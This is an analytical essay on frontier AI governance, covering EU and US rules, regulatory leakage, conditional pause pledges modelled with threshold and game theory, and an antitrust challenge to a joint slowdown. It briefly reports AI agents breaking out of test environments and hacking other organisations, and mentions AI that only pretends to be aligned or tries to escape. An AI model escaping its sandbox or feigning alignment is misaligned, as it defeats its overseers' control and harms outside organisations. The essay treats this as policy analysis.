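| EU AI Act | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Testing before release |
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Smaller companies, and capable models that needed less computing power |
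| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nearly the same size tests as California's | The same |
| China's generative AI measures | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Research, and models offered only abroad |
| US federal orders | A decision about one company | Every other company |

The EU AI Act has the widest reach. Under *Article 2*, it applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most advanced. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers who publish a smaller model's weights are exempt from some paperwork, but publishing the weights of a model above the threshold doesn't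 remove these duties. If DeepSeek offers a model of this size in the EU, it has the same duties as OpenAI.

Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, fine it up to 3% of global turnover, or have the model withdrawn, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It may not have enough staff to use these powers often. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

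A developer can show that it complies with the law by signing a voluntary code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign (Kroet, 2025), and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai aren't on the list either. The law still applies to companies that don't sign. Signing is a poor guide to who is careful, since Mistral signed and came last in the AI Safety Index, while Meta didn't sign and came fourth.

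The law's biggest gap may be what happens inside a company. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except "testing in real world conditions". The Commission is considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments this summer and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that lawyers doubt the law covers these incidents, because both happened during testing. If the lawyers are right, a developer that builds a very dangerous model and uses it only for its own research may have very few obligations under the law.

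California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. New York's law gives oversight to the state's Department of Financial Services. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois's legislature also passed a frontier safety bill this year.

Congress could replace all three. A June draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, two of its backers introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, on independent evaluation and incident reporting, and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September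 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate negotiators were working on their own bill, which would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

The Democrats then won both chambers in November. Chris Van Hollen, a candidate to lead the Senate, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). For now, no federal statute sets general safety duties for frontier developers.

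China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public there are exempt. The measures therefore affect Alibaba's chatbot in Shanghai much more than the Alibaba model weights that somebody downloads in São Paulo. They hardly affect OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't offer their models in mainland China.

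### When users move to a developer the rule doesn't cover

A rule that covers only some developers can make each of them safer and still make the average user's AI more dangerous. Suppose a covered developer has 70% of all use, with a risk of 1 per unit, and an uncovered one has 30%, with a risk of 5. The average risk is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2

A new rule halves the covered developer's risk. If no users switch developers, the average risk falls to 0.35 + 1.5 = 1.85. But the rule may also make the covered developer's models slower, more expensive or more likely to refuse requests, and some users may leave. Each percentage point of use that moves raises the average by 0.045, because it replaces a risk of 0.5 with a risk of 5. After about 7.8 points, which is only a ninth of the covered developer's use, the average is back at 2.2, and any further movement makes it worse than before the rule.

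This is the composition effect from Melitz's model of trade, but here it does harm. In Melitz's model, customers move to better firms and the average improves. A strategist who modelled one average developer with a risk of 2.2 would expect a rule that halves risk to bring it down to 1.1, and could not represent users leaving.

The danger depends mostly on how much worse the uncovered developer is.

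| Uncovered developer's risk | Movement that cancels the rule's benefit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70 points (everyone) |
| 2 | 23 points |
| 5 | 7.8 points |
| 10 | 3.7 points |

It takes more movement to cancel the benefit of a stricter rule, though a stricter rule probably also causes more movement. If the rule removed the covered developer's risk completely, a movement of 14 points would cancel the benefit.

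Risk per unit of use is a reasonable measure for misuse, such as people asking a model for help with a cyberattack. It is less suitable for the risk that a developer loses control of its most advanced system, because that may happen before anyone outside the company has used the system. For that risk, customers who move from a covered developer to an uncovered one matter mainly because the uncovered developer can spend their money on training.

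### Evidence from carbon leakage

Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy for decades. If one country taxes carbon, its steelmakers may lose customers to steelmakers abroad, who then emit more. Carbon leakage is the rise in emissions abroad as a share of the fall at home. At 100%, the tax doesn't reduce total emissions. The movement of 7.8 points in the AI example corresponds to leakage of exactly 100%.

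Most estimates of carbon leakage are far lower. Branger and Quirion (2014) reviewed 25 studies in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* and found typical estimates of 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%. In the AI example, 14% leakage moves only about 1 point of use, so the average risk falls to 1.895 instead of 1.85 and almost all of the benefit remains.

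Those estimates come mainly from simulations, and evidence from actual policies is mixed. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, found no sign that the EU's carbon market had caused leakage. But the EU gave its exposed industries many free permits, so the policy cost them less than it might have. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, found that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol increased the carbon contained in their imports from countries without such targets by about 8%.

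AI could easily leak more than steel, because a steel buyer has to pay for shipping, while a company that uses AI through a cloud service can sometimes change models by editing a line of code. In practice, the company also has to rewrite instructions, repeat its tests and get its lawyers to approve the new supplier. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported in mid-2025 that 11% of the teams it surveyed had switched AI supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. In the example, 11% of the covered developer's use is 7.7 points, which would almost exactly cancel the benefit if every switcher went to the careless developer. Real customers switch between suppliers in all directions. Movement on that scale is possible, but a modest safety rule probably wouldn't cause it.

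Carbon also leaks through fuel prices. When some countries burn less oil, its price falls and other countries burn more. AI chips are scarce, so a rule that made one developer buy fewer of them, as a limit on training might, could leave more for its rivals. An audit requirement wouldn't have this effect.

### Market access as leverage

Branger and Quirion also looked at border adjustments, which charge importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods. Average leakage in the studies fell from 14% to 6% with these adjustments, because buyers could no longer avoid the charge by buying abroad. The EU's AI Act similarly covers foreign developers that sell in the EU, so a customer in Paris who leaves Anthropic for Alibaba is still buying from a developer with the same legal duties. If a law covered only companies based in California, the customer could escape it by choosing Alibaba.

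Size limits also restrict leakage, because a small company that takes customers from large ones may grow until the rule covers it. Coverage can be delayed, since California uses the previous year's revenue. A company that gives its models away can also become very widely used without much revenue.

The EU can influence a foreign developer only if it wants to stay in the EU market. Suppose compliance would cost each of two companies 5% of its revenue. The one that earns 25% of its revenue in the EU complies, while the one that earns 2% there leaves. The company that stays may make its model safer for everyone to avoid the expense of training two versions, or it may just add a filter for European users.

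Even weak influence over a careless company can matter a lot. In the earlier example, suppose the uncovered developer reduces its risk by a tenth, from 5 to 4.5, to keep its European customers. The average risk falls to 1.7, and it would take 12.5 points of movement instead of 7.8 to cancel the benefit.

### Models that no rule can recall

Open weights limit this influence, because an order to withdraw a model doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded. If DeepSeek left the EU, Europeans would still have its current models.

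People who modify those copies mostly escape the rules as well. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that.

A rule therefore has to act on an open-weight model before its release. Leakage to open weights is also harder to reverse than leakage between companies. If a rule drives customers from Anthropic to OpenAI, a later rule can cover OpenAI, but if they switch to a model they run themselves, a later rule can cover only the next version. For now, the best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, which deters some users who need the strongest model from switching. That doesn't help much against someone who only needs a model good enough for a particular crime.

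### Orders to a single company

The strongest US measure of the year applied to one developer. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the government ordered the company to suspend access to that model and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026), the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

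The order shows that the government can stop a model within hours without a new law. It applied to the company with the highest score in the AI Safety Index and left its rivals' models available. Whether it reduced risk depends partly on where Fable's users went. Many could have switched to Anthropic's other models, which stayed online, and that would have left each developer's share about the same. Others may have gone to a less careful company.

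Other developers would have had trouble learning anything from the order. According to Anthropic, the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern", so a rival couldn't tell what to change to avoid a similar order. The government was also already in a dispute with Anthropic. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) notes that the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March. A company might reasonably have concluded that it should stay on good terms with the administration, which it could do without making its models safer.

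OpenAI has come under similar pressure. A commenter on an AI Futures Project proposal described both companies as "getting extrajudicially bossed around by the executive branch this year". The Institute for Law & AI argues that the Fable incident shows the need for a transparent framework with a proper legal basis. It calls the Great American AI Act the best attempt so far, but wants a version that overrides fewer state laws and gives federal agencies stronger powers.

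### A limit on every American developer

One proposal would cover all American frontier developers and no foreign ones. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four ways to implement it, roughly in order of difficulty.

- The government temporarily stops all improvement of frontier models, for instance by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
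- Companies must spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish, leaving 5% for capability research.
- Companies may use AI to speed up their research only if the AI finished training at least nine months ago.
- Outside assessors estimate the risk that each company creates, and the government sets a maximum.

The AI Futures Project would choose either the second option or the third, not both, and thinks the fourth would be best if the government could run it well. It is confident that a strict limit would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members expect between 2027 and 2030.

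The 70% rule sets the same threshold for every company but would affect them differently. Suppose one company already spends 65% of its computing power on customers and another spends 30%. The first has to find customers for another 5% and the second for another 40%. If the second can't, its chips sit idle. As with Kupiec and Sharpe's margin requirement, the effect depends on who is furthest from the limit, which the average doesn't show. The AI Futures Project sees an advantage in simple rules of this kind, because a government can't easily use them to punish a company it dislikes. Risk assessments depend on judgement and are easier to abuse, but they would let a careful company go faster than a careless one.

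A limit on each company's risk also doesn't limit the total risk. The AI Futures Project's example starts from the same 18-month takeoff and 75% risk as Gan's model. The project thinks regulation could reduce the risk to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China, and that with three companies this means an average risk of roughly 1% a month. If that is the risk from each company and their failures are independent, the total reaches 40% after 17 months. If regulation stretches takeoff to 30 months, the total reaches 60%, and keeping it at 40% would require a limit of about 0.6% a month for each company. With six companies, 17 months at 1% a month gives a total of 64%.

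### What the plan assumes about developers abroad

One objection is that China would overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is 4 to 8 months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely. Chinese developers would slow down too, because much of their progress comes from training on American models' answers and using American algorithms. If they took a year to close a six-month lead, they would be moving at half their usual speed.

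Climate policy researchers would call this negative leakage, because a limit on the covered developers also holds back the uncovered ones. Negative leakage is the plan's most important assumption about foreign developers, and the hardest to check in advance. A Chinese company that copies American models because copying is cheap might do more original research once there was nothing new to copy. Its past dependence on American models reflects past American policy, and Lucas warned against using such evidence to predict behavior under a new policy.

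The plan also treats China as one developer. The time available depends on the fastest Chinese company, not the average one, and the danger once that time runs out depends on how careful that company is. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training data, while DeepSeek got an F in every domain of the index listed earlier, so a strategist would want to know which of them is likely to be faster.

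The AI Futures Project would have American developers speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That requires the government to know how close the nearest rival is. If the estimate could be wrong by three months and American companies need two months to restart, only seven of the twelve months are safe to use. The AI Futures Project accepts that a domestic limit can gain about a year at most, and would prefer an international limit. It also argues that racing may not preserve the lead, since American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a determined state.

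More basically, readers objected that no existing law clearly lets the government do any of this. One estimated that passing a new law and writing the detailed rules would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency bills within days. Others pointed out that the plan relies on auditors having the same access as employees, which METR has had at Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed. Until a law requires that access, a company can withdraw it as soon as auditors find something that would slow the company down.

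## Pledges to pause that depend on other developers

Until a law covers every developer, a pause depends on promises. A developer can promise to pause whatever its rivals do, or it can make a conditional pledge, which takes effect only if named developers also pause. In 2026 Anthropic replaced an unconditional promise with conditional ones, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke in favour of a slowdown that others would join. Several conditional pledges may or may not produce a pause, depending on how their conditions interact.

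### Who goes first

The sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out how this happens in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his main example, a riot, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

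If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, somebody still breaks a window, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably describe one as a mob and the other as peaceful citizens with a vandal among them.

Granovetter also considered crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About four people riot if the standard deviation is 12, but nearly everyone does if it is 13.

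The same arithmetic applies to five AI developers that each pause once a certain number of the others have.

| Thresholds | Average | Developers that pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 0, 2, 2, 2, 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |

A strategist who modelled a representative developer with a threshold of 2 would get the last row and conclude that nobody will ever pause. In the top row, one company's decision to pause leads all the others to pause too. In the middle row, the company that pauses first loses its lead and achieves very little.

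When no developer has a threshold of 0, none will pause first, so no pause begins. The five developers in the last row therefore need an agreement to start pausing on the same day. Each would then keep to the pause, because it would see four others pausing.

The agreement can start with only some of the developers. In the middle row, suppose the developers draw up a pledge that takes effect when three of them have signed. A developer with a threshold of 2 can sign safely, since it would have to pause only if at least two others did too. Four developers sign and pause, and the fifth, which has a threshold of 4, then joins them. A government could get the same result by ordering just one of the developers with a threshold of 2 to pause.

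The model counts rivals without distinguishing between them, although a leading developer cares far more about a pause by a company one month behind it than by one a year behind. The model also assumes that everyone can see who has acted, but a company can say it has stopped a training run and secretly continue it.

### Would they keep the pause?

A threshold is meaningful only if the developer would pause once enough of the others had. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but any company that slows alone risks defeat. Axios calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but the description fits an assurance game equally well. The two games differ in what a company would do if it knew that its rivals had paused, and they call for different policies.

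These illustrative payoffs are for one developer with one rival, and higher numbers are better.

| | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | Both race | It pauses, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A developer with the payoffs in the top row does better by racing whether or not its rival pauses, so it will promise to pause and then cheat. A developer with the payoffs in the bottom row wants to race only if its rival is racing, perhaps because it fears a catastrophe more than it values first place. It would keep a mutual pause without any threat of punishment if it trusted its rival to keep it too.

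If the developer thinks its rival will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 4q + 1 × (1 − q) and racing is worth 3q + 2 × (1 − q), so pausing is better when q is above one half.

With more rivals, relying on the average level of trust can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a developer has four rivals, a pause works only if all of them join, and the payoffs are otherwise the same. The developer is 99% sure that each of three rivals will pause and 50% sure that the fourth will. The chance that all four pause is 0.99³ × 0.5, or about 49%, so the developer should race. A strategist who gave every rival the average reliability of 86.75% would calculate a 57% chance and advise the developer to pause.

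If four of five developers would keep a pause and the fifth would cheat, the strategist has two main options, one of which is to change the cheater's payoffs. The cheater gains 1 by cheating on a rival that has paused, so the expected penalty must exceed 1. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the penalty itself must exceed 2.

The other option is for the four to pause without the fifth. Whether this works depends partly on the fifth's position. If it is nine months behind, the others can pause for most of nine months before it catches up, but if it is in the lead, their pause only helps it get further ahead. It also depends on how many rivals each of the four requires to pause with it. Suppose these thresholds are 3, 3, 3 and 4. The developer that requires all four of its rivals to pause will stay out because of the cheater. Each of the remaining three then sees only two others pausing,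 so they drop out too. If the most demanding developer had required only three, all four could have kept the pause despite the cheater.

Someone who models five developers as identical won't think to ask which one is likely to cheat and how far behind it is. They will see no need for inspections if they assume all five are trustworthy, or dismiss voluntary agreements altogether if they assume all five would cheat.

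A company's public promise to pause is weak evidence that it will, because a company that planned to cheat would make the same promise. Letting outsiders inspect its training runs would be better evidence of good faith.

### Anthropic's conditional promises

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. The promise did not depend on what other developers did. In Granovetter's terms, Anthropic had promised a threshold of 0 for pausing whenever its safeguards fell short.

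Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. An appendix sets out what it will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

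- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay if necessary.
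- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These promises to delay leave a large gap, because neither applies if a rival is level with Anthropic and any relevant competitor is careless. Anthropic may well be in that position now, since tests disagree about which company is ahead and some of its competitors have poor safety records. A condition that covers every competitor also lets the least careful one prevent the promise from applying, much as the laziest builder determines whether the city wall in Varian's example protects anyone.

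Anthropic says it made the change because the total risk depends on several developers. It argues that if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this hasn't happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is plausible for a company in the middle of the pack but weaker for one with a long lead, which is presumably why Anthropic retained a promise to delay if it has such a lead.

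GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequately replacing them.

Granovetter's cascade could also run in reverse, with developers weakening their safeguards because others have. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it promised to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective. If five developers would each weaken their safeguards after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others had, one careless release would eventually lead all five to do so.

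Anthropic's new policy gives rivals some of the information that conditional pledges require. Anthropic will publish a report on the risks from its models every three to six months, and it aims to have independent experts review each one. It hopes that other developers will demonstrate their own precautions just as clearly. Version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic adopted in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

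### Calls for a shared slowdown

Demis Hassabis, then running Google DeepMind, refused to sign a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought a pause by the signatories alone would be useless. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to join. He replied "I think so", according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Both responses fit a developer that would pause only if all the others did.

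In June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A meaningful pause would need well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. It would also need rules about what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic thought that a developer could pause alone immediately, but that this would mostly just change which company was in front.

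By this account, Anthropic is in an assurance game and would keep a pause that others kept. But it also warned that the incentive to cheat would be enormous, because a company that secretly kept working could take the lead. It evidently thinks some of its rivals may be in a prisoner's dilemma.

Critics doubt verification most. The analyst Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that tracking scattered computers, private data centres and research around the world is far harder than watching nuclear sites, and called Anthropic's post more strategic marketing than a concrete plan. The Council on Foreign Relations published a commentary describing the proposal as an extremely complex arms control process. Anthropic acknowledges the difficulty. It noted that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that earlier verification systems took decades to build.

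Hassabis went further in July. Semafor reported that he proposed an American standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch and could coordinate a slowdown among frontier labs if it found major risks. The rules would cover open and closed frontier models from any country, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Such a body could solve the problem of who slows down first by telling everyone to start on the same day, but it would still need some power over developers abroad.

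On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Its central demand is that companies improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on the risks can keep up (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). A few days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

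Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Hassabis, by then Google DeepMind's chair, all agreed the same day that a slower pace was needed. Their agreement doesn't reveal much about how many other developers would have to pause before each of them did. A developer that will pause only after everyone else has can endorse the essay as sincerely as one ready to pause tomorrow.

### The employees' letter and Plan A

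Employees of the frontier companies had already tried to make a joint slowdown possible. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,224 signatures when it came out on 28 July and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison. It describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

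Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the workers' letter as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The workers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made the letter easier to sign, because someone who thought a pause premature could still want the option.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a count of signatures from the day the letter came out. The percentages are rough because the employee numbers come from LinkedIn.

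| Company | Share of employees who signed | Signatures | Employees (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

About 4% of the three companies' employees signed, but the share at Anthropic was five times the share at Google DeepMind. A larger share of senior people signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing. If xAI's staff are less worried, the letter has the least support at the company whose cooperation the others would most want to be sure of.

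Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI wrote that at some point AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. It didn't say how much acceleration would be too much. A conditional pledge needs a trigger that others can check, because without one a company can always say the condition hasn't been met.

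Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, criticised the letter for understating the danger. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that anyone would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed this way about its safety. He also doubted that security measures or oversight could contain self-improving AI. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter understates the danger, but thought stronger wording would have lost it important signatures.

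About two weeks before the letter, *AI 2040: Plan A* had proposed a much more definite arrangement, in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence. In Granovetter's terms, this reduces the number of parties that have to trust each other. Ten developers no longer need to guess one another's thresholds if two governments agree and each controls the developers on its own territory. The governments could still be in a prisoner's dilemma, which is why the plan depends on verification. After the letter, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, became substantially more optimistic that the world would choose wisely, and published revised odds that he called guesses.

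### The White House accord

The agreement the companies signed called for much less. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". The one-page document calls for four layers of checks on the companies' work, including outside evaluations and independent board-level oversight, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

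The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and has no penalties for a company that breaks it, so it does not remove a developer's gain from cheating in the payoffs above. It also sets no limit on speed, so Gan's model predicts that the race would continue.

All five American developers in the AI Safety Index signed the accord, but none of the four from China and France did. An American company that fears a Chinese rival therefore has as much reason to hurry as before. The accord does include xAI, which was largely absent from the employees' letter. xAI may have found the accord easier to sign because it asks for audits instead of a slower pace.

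Audits could still help make conditional pledges possible. If the same outside evaluators worked at every company and could tell each one what the others were training, a developer in an assurance game would have some of the evidence it needs before it pauses. Audits that report only to a company's own board wouldn't provide that evidence.

Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu notes that the document refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", so the government could still impose something stricter.

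### Is a joint slowdown legal?

American competition law makes a simultaneous agreement risky. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) on behalf of subscribers across the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs say the companies made this agreement largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei.

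The plaintiffs also cite the July letter as evidence that the coordination began earlier (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They object to the four companies taking a "shortcut" by agreeing among themselves, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules. Nick Rowley, their lead lawyer, thinks AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

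The suit would therefore let a developer pause alone but forbid the simultaneous agreement that developers need when none of them will go first. A cascade, in which each developer pauses once enough others have, falls between the two. US law generally lets a company copy its rivals if it decides to independently. If five developers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 (the number of others that must pause first), each could watch the others and pause without making an agreement. But a company that announces "we will pause if you do" is making something close to an offer, and a rival that publicly accepts it gives the plaintiffs their best evidence. Public statements of general agreement seem a much weaker basis for a case, though the court hasn't decided that.

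The companies disagree about how much antitrust law matters here. Amodei wrote that the government needn't take part in the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. Both could be right, since Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in safety, which two companies can do with separate audits, whereas agreeing on how fast to train is legally much riskier. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, also expected antitrust problems with a coordinated slowdown.

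On 4 September, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). But states can't exempt companies from federal antitrust law just by asking them to coordinate. Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

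Federal regulators could issue guidance on what the companies may discuss, a smaller step than the waiver Amodei wants. That could make it safer for them to share test results and inspect one another's claims. If no developer is willing to pause first, the guidance would probably have to explicitly allow the companies to agree on a starting date.

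## How safety plans change with the mix of developers

Until a law or a pledge slows all developers down, people who work on AI safety have to plan around the developers that exist. A safety method that takes six months to apply won't help a company that won't wait a week. Advice for staff at the leading company may be wrong for staff at the fourth-place company.

### From proven safety to open war

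One way to sort developers is by how much they can and will do about misaligned AI.

- The most cautious kind makes a safety case, an argument open to inspection that its AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It might have to show that the AI has less than a 1% chance of escaping in its first year of use, and less than 5% even if the AI tries hard to get out.
- A rushed but reasonable developer understands the danger but is in too much of a hurry to be that careful.
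- A rushed and unreasonable developer is bad at safety work and unwilling to put much effort into it.
- A developer in a war for survival may think defeat is as bad as an AI takeover, in which case it will accept enormous risks from its own AI.

A company in a close race probably can't make a convincing safety case for very powerful AI. It would have to protect its model from the best state hackers and show that the model isn't just pretending to be aligned. If it stopped until it could do both, it might lose years, and less careful rivals would take its place. Planning for rushed developers is therefore worthwhile, even for people who would prefer that no developer rushed.

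Suppose ten of a company's thousand researchers are seriously worried about misalignment. The company's leaders aren't, but they will let the ten do their work as long as that is less trouble than firing them. The ten can collect evidence of danger and do alignment research, but they can introduce only safety measures that take few resources and barely slow anyone else down.

What the ten should do depends on the other companies. If their employer is clearly in the lead, worried people elsewhere can help by doing research that the ten can adopt. A careful company that is well behind may achieve more this way than by making its own weaker AI a little safer.

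If several companies have equally capable AI and only some of them are careless, the ten employees should concentrate on stopping their own company from causing a disaster. They can leave research that benefits everyone to the careful companies, whose AI can help with it just as well. The ten have the same employer and budget whatever the other companies are like, so a strategist who modelled only their company would always give them the same advice.

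### Could ten people make a difference?

Critics doubt that the ten would get enough computing power. Ten people out of a thousand might expect 1% of it. Optimists hope for 3%, because managers would agree to some obviously sensible requests. Pessimists expect about 0.3%, because the company has less use for this work than for its other research. Some useful work is possible even with 0.3%.

A more serious objection is that almost every useful safety measure makes somebody's job harder. Even asking another team how its systems work takes that team's time. Retrospectively checking records of how staff used the company's AI is one of the few exceptions, and it might win support if it also gave the company information it wanted.

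The ten would also need influence. Ten typical safety researchers might not gain it, though a few well-chosen people with political skill might. The company could keep the ten away from the riskiest projects, or decide that worried people cause trouble and stop hiring them. If AI did most of the research, the leadership might run its most important project with a small trusted group and not tell the ten.

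Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research still thinks a few employees could remove much of the risk using techniques that take little effort. But he is now less keen on this plan and more interested in pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay by the head of a think tank that lobbies policymakers, quotes him as saying that researchers now know "a list of 40 things" that would probably remove much of the problem, none of which seems very hard. He has also lowered his estimate of how many of these things companies have the time or appetite to do.

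### When a safety budget is a useful idea

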